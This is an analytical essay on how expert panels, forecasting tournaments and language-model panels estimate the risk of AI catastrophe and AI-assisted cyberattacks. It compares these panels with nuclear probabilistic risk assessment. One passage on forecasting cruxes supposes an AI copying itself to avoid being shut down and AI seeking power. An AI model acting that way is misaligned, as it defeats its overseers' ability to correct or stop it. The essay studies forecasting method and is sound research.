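The method can give most or all of the weight to the best-scoring expert even when no expert scores well. In the political violence study, all 15 experts whom Calleo scored had scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight. In the oil study, one of six experts received all the weight with a score of 0.011.

Calleo used simulated panels to test whether this concentration helps. Each panel had eight experts and 20 calibration questions, and either two or four of the experts were miscalibrated. Calleo scored the combined distributions on 40 new questions, using a measure that penalizes both wide ranges and misses. The table gives the total penalty as a percentage of the penalty for equal weights, so lower is better.

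| Weights | Penalty on new questions |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 100% |
| Performance, with the cutoff that scored best on the calibration questions | 94–101% |
| Performance, with no cutoff | 81–84% |

With the usual cutoff, one or two experts received nearly all the weight, and the result was little better than equal weighting. Without the cutoff, the weight was spread over the equivalent of three or four experts, and the combination was clearly better. Correcting the scores for related questions did not improve the forecasts and often made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for everyone, but most of the bad experts still scored below the good ones.

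The experts were invented, so the result depends on how Calleo designed them. In the real panels that Colson and Cooke studied, performance weights with a cutoff usually beat equal weights on held-out questions, though by a different measure. Both results are consistent with the view that tests can identify poor experts but are too short to identify the best one. An analyst who accepts this should reduce the influence of experts who do badly and keep several of the rest.

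Cooke's proof that experts do best by answering honestly requires a cutoff above zero, but an analyst could set a very low one before seeing any scores. Calleo did not test such a cutoff.

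## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

The WASH-1400 team used judgment only for individual steps of an accident. Participants in the largest panels on AI catastrophe estimate its overall probability directly, although some AI risk models use expert estimates for each step.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

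Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
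| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Doubters said an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Superforecasters and experts seem to disagree mostly about what powerful AI would do, rather than when it will arrive. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that allows a rough check. Among those who answered it, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ninefold gap. Assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrives by 2070, they gave 1% and 6%. If the gap came mainly from experts expecting powerful AI sooner, this shared assumption should have removed most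 of it, but the gap was still sixfold.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for forecasts about years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. High scorers gave lower estimates of risk, but the score measures knowledge of the group's opinions, which may have little to do with knowledge of AI. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

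The choice of participants probably affected the gap too. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted the full report as finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

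According to the same discussion, estimates of extinction risk in a separate survey of the public were lower by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the format had affected tournament participants less, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of this effect would be a factor of 1,000, larger than any gap in the table.

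*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, although the tournament's organizers had hoped that each would learn from the other.

### The first questions to resolve

The tournament also asked short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

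| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is some evidence for trusting the experts more about AI, but it is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. All four outcomes depend on how fast AI improved overall, so one surprise could have caused every miss, as with Calleo's eight questions on terrorist attacks.

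The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that assumes nothing will change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports the use of a large panel.

The institute then checked whether people who did well on these questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. So far, short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

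### Skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the institute held a more intensive discussion with 22 people, 11 who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows:

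| Group | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Ratio | 250 | 167 |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussion. The institute selected people from the two ends of the range of opinion, so the 250-fold gap does not measure how much experts in general disagree. It does show that people can still disagree after long and serious argument. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

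The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' estimates implied that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 points. Concerned participants wanted to see how research on controlling AI's goals turned out, while skeptics wanted to see whether AI would be shown to seek power or help create lethal technology.

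Despite their different headline figures, the skeptics and the concerned group gave similar answers to some longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450.

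Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, and it stems from different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals. The Peach Bottom panel was similarly split between two theories, but researchers could then model how molten metal spreads. No comparable analysis is available for choosing between the skeptics' starting point and the concerned group's.

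### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys monthly. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. It also has 60 superforecasters. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, they qualified by ranking in the top 2% of an earlier tournament or by certification from a forecasting company. The institute also surveys members of the public for comparison.

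In the wave of May 19 to June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates under different assumptions about progress to 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by then. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

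| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the typical expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

Even the 10% is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, although AI advanced faster than they expected between the two studies. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. LEAP's experts include many economists and industry specialists, while the 2022 figure came from 30 AI experts in a tournament that had recruited heavily among effective altruists. Neither study supports the conclusion that experts became less worried.

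Separate scenarios are better than a single question because they show how much the estimate depends on the speed of progress. To get one overall figure, though, a reader also needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP tried to provide this in an earlier survey, which asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, since someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose that scenario thinks there is no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal raised the problem in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

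Other LEAP questions are precise enough to pass the clairvoyance test in a difficult case. The panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the institute did not count the suspension as a restriction on initial public release.

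### Ranking 24 risks

A study by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT produced much higher figures. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, and 214 completed all three rounds. MIT's page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks.

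For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts did this twice, the second time assuming practical, cost-effective measures against the risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the average probability of the top level for the five risks with the highest average severity:

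| Risk | No new measures | With practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The Delphi study's 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1%. Most of the difference probably comes from their definitions of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths.

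LEAP also asked about a smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its experts gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi figures. The two studies, which seemed to differ about a hundredfold, may therefore largely agree, though the comparison is loose because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

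The Delphi figures could also be higher because the researchers used means, whereas LEAP used medians. If eight experts say 2% and two say 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 17.6%. This choice matters when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues found they did over how much probability to give the catastrophic level.

Analysts also cannot add up the 24 risks as they would the paths through an event tree in a PRA, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures in this way.

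The scale also has a gap. Severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The gap arose because the researchers raised the upper threshold after a pilot test, when they found that some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year.

The study was meant to set priorities, and it does separate the most serious risks from the rest. The top five are too close to rank, with average severity scores from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This argument holds only if the percentages are roughly right, and they say the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts had no record of tested forecasts, many had volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own areas, where they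 may have been especially worried.

### How the designs compare with the nuclear studies

| Feature | NUREG-1150 and pipe-break panels | 2022 tournament | LEAP | 2025 Delphi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | One to four months to prepare, then an interview | Up to four months of online teamwork | Typically 44 minutes per survey | Three online rounds in three months |
| Breaking down the question | A tree or set of ratios for each expert | None for catastrophe itself | Scenarios for AI progress | 24 overlapping risks |
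| Recorded reasons | Each expert's argument, beside the numbers | Team summaries | Written by individuals | Optional comments |
| Tests of the experts | General-knowledge practice only | Earlier forecasts, and short-term questions | Earlier forecasts for superforecasters, and short-term questions | None |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding report, gives the figure for LEAP, which covers a whole survey with several questions. The nuclear panelists had far more time, but the skeptics in the 2023 study worked for 80 hours and hardly changed their views, so more time alone would probably not settle the disagreement about AI.

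Experts could still give better answers with more time if they used it to break the question down. Someone who gives 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 has combined judgments about what AI will be able to do, what goals it will have, whether it could kill hundreds of millions of people and whether anyone would stop it. The skeptical and concerned groups differed on all four. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which judgments produced it, or replace a weak one and recalculate the result.

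LEAP's experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts for the founding report, far more than most nuclear panels recorded. But survey respondents give their reasons alongside a number, while the NUREG-1150 staff calculated the number from the parts each expert stated. An online form also has no interviewer to notice when an expert's reasons contradict the number, whereas the pipe-break team often caught such contradictions.

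Between rounds, the Delphi researchers also showed experts charts of everyone's ratings, which the NUREG-1150 analysts had avoided doing. Agreement in the later rounds is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in the first round would have been.

The AI panels are better in other respects. Replacing one of the six experts on the Peach Bottom shell could have moved the average a lot, whereas replacing one of LEAP's 330 would barely change the median. The institute can also compare the experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public, groups that the NUREG-1150 study did not include.

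LEAP can also repeat its questions, which matters because the field changes monthly and an estimate without a recent date is of little use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected about nine months earlier. By contrast, the Yucca Mountain project took eight years to reconvene its volcano panel.

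The AI panels' greatest advantage is that many of their questions will resolve within a few years. The forecasting institute has therefore already done more to check its participants than the NUREG-1150 and pipe-break analysts did to check theirs. So far it has found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This leaves open whether better calibration questions can exist for AI catastrophe.

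### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that these panels ask for the wrong quantity. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.) He thinks uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, and that a single probability mixes ignorance with chance.

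He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Sides known to have a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | Stars among the sides you have seen | 1/3 |
| Plausibility | Sides that could have a star | 4/6 |

Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, is C. Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

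He uses this to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the skeptical and concerned groups. The following values are invented, but they reproduce the groups' initial probabilities:

| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | almost 100% |

With these values, both groups have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the case against it. The example shows that probabilities alone can leave the source of a disagreement unclear, but it probably does not describe these two groups. Lohn concludes from their stated reasons that the concerned group had more evidence for catastrophe in mind and the skeptics had more evidence against it.

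His formula for probability also gives strange results when there is little evidence. If you had seen only one side of the die and it had a star, C would be 1/6 and N would be 0, so the probability of a star would be 100%, which is unjustified with five sides unseen.

Combining experts' judgments is even harder. Suppose one expert is 15% sure of a catastrophe and another is 20% sure. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% mean ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. If they mean ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's.

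Suppose two experts assign weights of 0.15 and 0.20 to catastrophe and all their remaining weight to safety, leaving none for ignorance. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight on catastrophe is combined with the other's on safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

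| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two answers can produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers about AI. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of each part and rescaling. The pipe-break staff averaged their panelists' estimates in much the same way.

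Lohn admits that the rules can give conflicting and even paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as much a guess as any probability. He adds that analysts have had more practice estimating and calibrating probabilities, so the newer measures may be less accurate. His main aim is clearer communication. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the approach, grants that it describes evidence much as people naturally summarize it.

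There are good reasons to keep probability as the main measure. Analysts can define it by the bets a person would accept and score it against what happens, as the tests of experts in earlier sections did. A regulator also needs a probability to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of nearly 100% could justify almost any amount, small or large. Nuclear analysts faced the same mixture of chance and ignorance and asked experts for a distribution over an unknown frequency, although Lohn objects that such distributions often impose a shape that nobody can justify.

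Lohn recommends only that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, about how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. The answers would be useful even without numbers. In answering the second question, anyone who expects a catastrophe would list reasons against it, which is the step that helped most in Koriat's experiments.

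## AI risk models that ask experts for each step

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has come closer to the nuclear method than the forecasting panels have. Its researchers split an AI-assisted cyberattack into steps, ask experts for a number at each step, and multiply the numbers to estimate yearly damage.

### A two-hour pilot

SaferAI began with one step of a risk model. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group with help from an AI system was to create and deploy working malware against a large company. The experts started from a 25% estimate for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had made in another study.

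The researchers described the AI by its performance on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts to estimate the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest puzzle the AI could reliably solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to make a private estimate, discuss it and revise it.

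Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers also excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The rest put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40–65% with an AI that could solve all of Cybench.

That last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. These are their estimates for the fourth puzzle:

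| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI this good would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Agreement within a group was therefore weak evidence that the group was right. The NUREG-1150 analysts had feared this kind of drift.

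Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles would not settle the dispute. They recommended uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

### From one step to yearly damage

In December 2025 SaferAI published a full method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

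1. Choose a few scenarios that represent the larger risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor as it would be without AI.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as a benchmark, for each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor changes as AI gets better on that measure.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution for the total harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies, and the targets from small businesses to large infrastructure. In every model, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

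Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 | 100% |

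Because the factors are multiplied, the damage rises 3.6-fold even though no factor rises by more than 60%. Errors multiply too, so an expert who overestimates all four factors by 30% overestimates the damage by a factor of almost three. The last column gives each factor's share of the increase, calculated with logarithms as Murray and colleagues do. For example, the number of attempts accounts for ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.6, or 32%.

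The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, just as the probability for the backup cooling system in a reactor's event tree depends on the events before it.

For the figures without AI, the researchers used reports from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. These data are incomplete because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. A specialist reviewed each model. To test this kind of review, SaferAI secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine figures were right.

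### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI questions its experts using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). The experts follow the same sequence as the volunteers who made forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They make private estimates, hold a group discussion, and then make private estimates again, and the analysts combine the results. The discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

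For each number, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. An expert might guess that there are 40 criminal groups of some kind, and be 80% confident that there are between 20 and 100. Letting experts choose their own confidence level, instead of asking for a 90% range, is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

The analysts turn this three-point estimate into a curve that peaks at 40 and has 80% of its probability between 20 and 100. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which only covers values from 0 to 1. For counts and dollar amounts they use a related distribution, PERT, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m is the peak, and b is the maximum.

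The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full study, and nine took part. They made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, work on this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

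### Combining the answers

The analysts combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs give a distribution of yearly damage that weights every expert equally.

Using one expert's answers throughout each run matters because people who give a high answer to one question often give a high answer to the next. Suppose one expert expects 20 attackers with a 2% chance of success each, and another expects 200 attackers with a 10% chance. Their estimates imply 0.4 and 20 successful attacks, which average 10.2. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each factor, the average would be 6.6, and half of the runs would combine one expert's number of attackers with the other's chance of success.

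### What the nine models found

The nine experts could provide estimates for only one of the nine risk models, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. They instructed it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

Expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

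The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the expected damage also fell because some of the estimates without AI had long upper tails, which the simulated experts replaced with narrow, symmetric ranges. For example, a PERT curve that runs from 1 to 30 and peaks at 2 has a mean of 6.5. Replacing it with one that runs from 1 to 6 and peaks at 3 raises the best guess by half but lowers the mean to 3.2. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

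The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure with AI was a third of their figure without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The pipe-break interviewers would probably have asked about both of these responses.

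Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated panel on the small-business scenario to compare it with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates for each step were multiplied together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The mean of the human results was also above their middle half, so a minority of very high estimates largely determined it, as one expert's estimates did in the Livermore earthquake study.

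If the simulated experts were as cautious in the other eight scenarios, those results may be much too low. Murray and colleagues accept this possibility and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI they call "current" is also a year old. Anyone can use the mapping from benchmarks to damage to get an estimate for a more capable system, but once AI solves every benchmark task, better systems will all get the same estimate.

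### Whether the steps help

One commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that the experts would do better if they were given a description of a new AI system and asked to estimate the total yearly damage. In the commenter's view, reactor analysts learn a lot from modelling how a plant's parts interact, but multiplying attackers by attempts by damage teaches little. The multiplication also leaves out how attackers and defenders would react to each other, which experts can consider when they estimate the total directly.

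SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and that a single total would not show which factor drives the risk, which defenders need to know. The commenter was not persuaded by the point about agreement, arguing that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organizers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model themselves.

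The commenter is right about this. In the European exercise on a French reactor, most of the disagreement disappeared once the teams shared a fault tree and data. But the argument only justifies SaferAI asking experts for an overall estimate as well as estimates for each step. SaferAI's researchers grant that they may lose the accuracy gained from narrow questions when they combine the answers. They could measure how much the two approaches differ by using both with the same panel.

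### Broad bands instead of point estimates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues against aiming for precise probabilities for events with little or no history. Assessors instead choose probability bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten.

An assessor starts from the AI system and not from a list of known attacks. The assessor works through its capabilities, its knowledge and its affordances (the tools and access it has), and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor then chooses a likelihood band and a severity level for each path, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook compiles the results into a report card. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the scale has ten levels, and the suggested formula for likelihood has three parts:

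P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Uncertainty accumulates quickly when each probability is given as a band. Suppose an assessor puts the first probability between 10% and 100% and each of the other two between 1% and 10%. Their product is then anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of 1,000. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew each value independently and uniformly on a logarithmic scale from its band would give a narrower range, with a 90% interval covering a factor of about 46. The extra precision comes from assuming that the three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

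Bands therefore reflect the uncertainty better where one mistaken belief about AI could distort every step. They are less useful for tracking change, because a risk could triple and stay in the same band. The approach also covers many more hazards than SaferAI's nine scenarios, though SaferAI's researchers warn that choosing scenarios could be overwhelming.

### Language models as the panel

Human panels cost $10,000 and take eight weeks per scenario, which is too slow and expensive to keep up with AI development. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) therefore tested whether language models could replace the whole panel. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.

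Their panel is usually five copies of one language model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons, then revises them over Delphi rounds. Another copy writes the summaries for these rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first gave the panel calibration questions. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest in a single round. These are the results for the two frontier models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

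| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error, in percentage points | Error from using the other agents' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BountyBench | 0.97 and 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 and 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 and 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The errors are small, but the BountyBench correlations make the estimation look harder than it was. Agents score very differently on the benchmark's three task types, so using only the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

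Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlations on Cybench and CyberGym then fell to −0.22 and −0.40. They were negative because removing a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, as in Cooke's coin example. The panel had therefore done well because it knew which AI systems were stronger. That knowledge is relevant, but it is different from knowing how many criminal groups will use the systems or how much a victim will lose. As calibration questions, the benchmark questions come from a neighbouring subject.

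The stated ranges were much worse than the best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals, which a Monte Carlo simulation requires. An analyst could use the panel's central estimates but would have to get the uncertainty from another source.

### Comparison with human panels

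Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. On SaferAI's pilot questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by an average of 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points on average, so how closely it agrees with experts depends on which group it is compared with.

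On SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated panels matched the human medians well for probabilities but less well for counts. Their estimates of the ransom payment were also much lower than the human ones. The question listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 by those who do. According to their written reasons, most of the simulated panelists started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. The question had failed the clairvoyance test. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1 was within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

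The third study was a 2019 elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 mm, while both language models gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models were thus least reliable for distant and unfamiliar conditions, which are also the hardest for people to judge.

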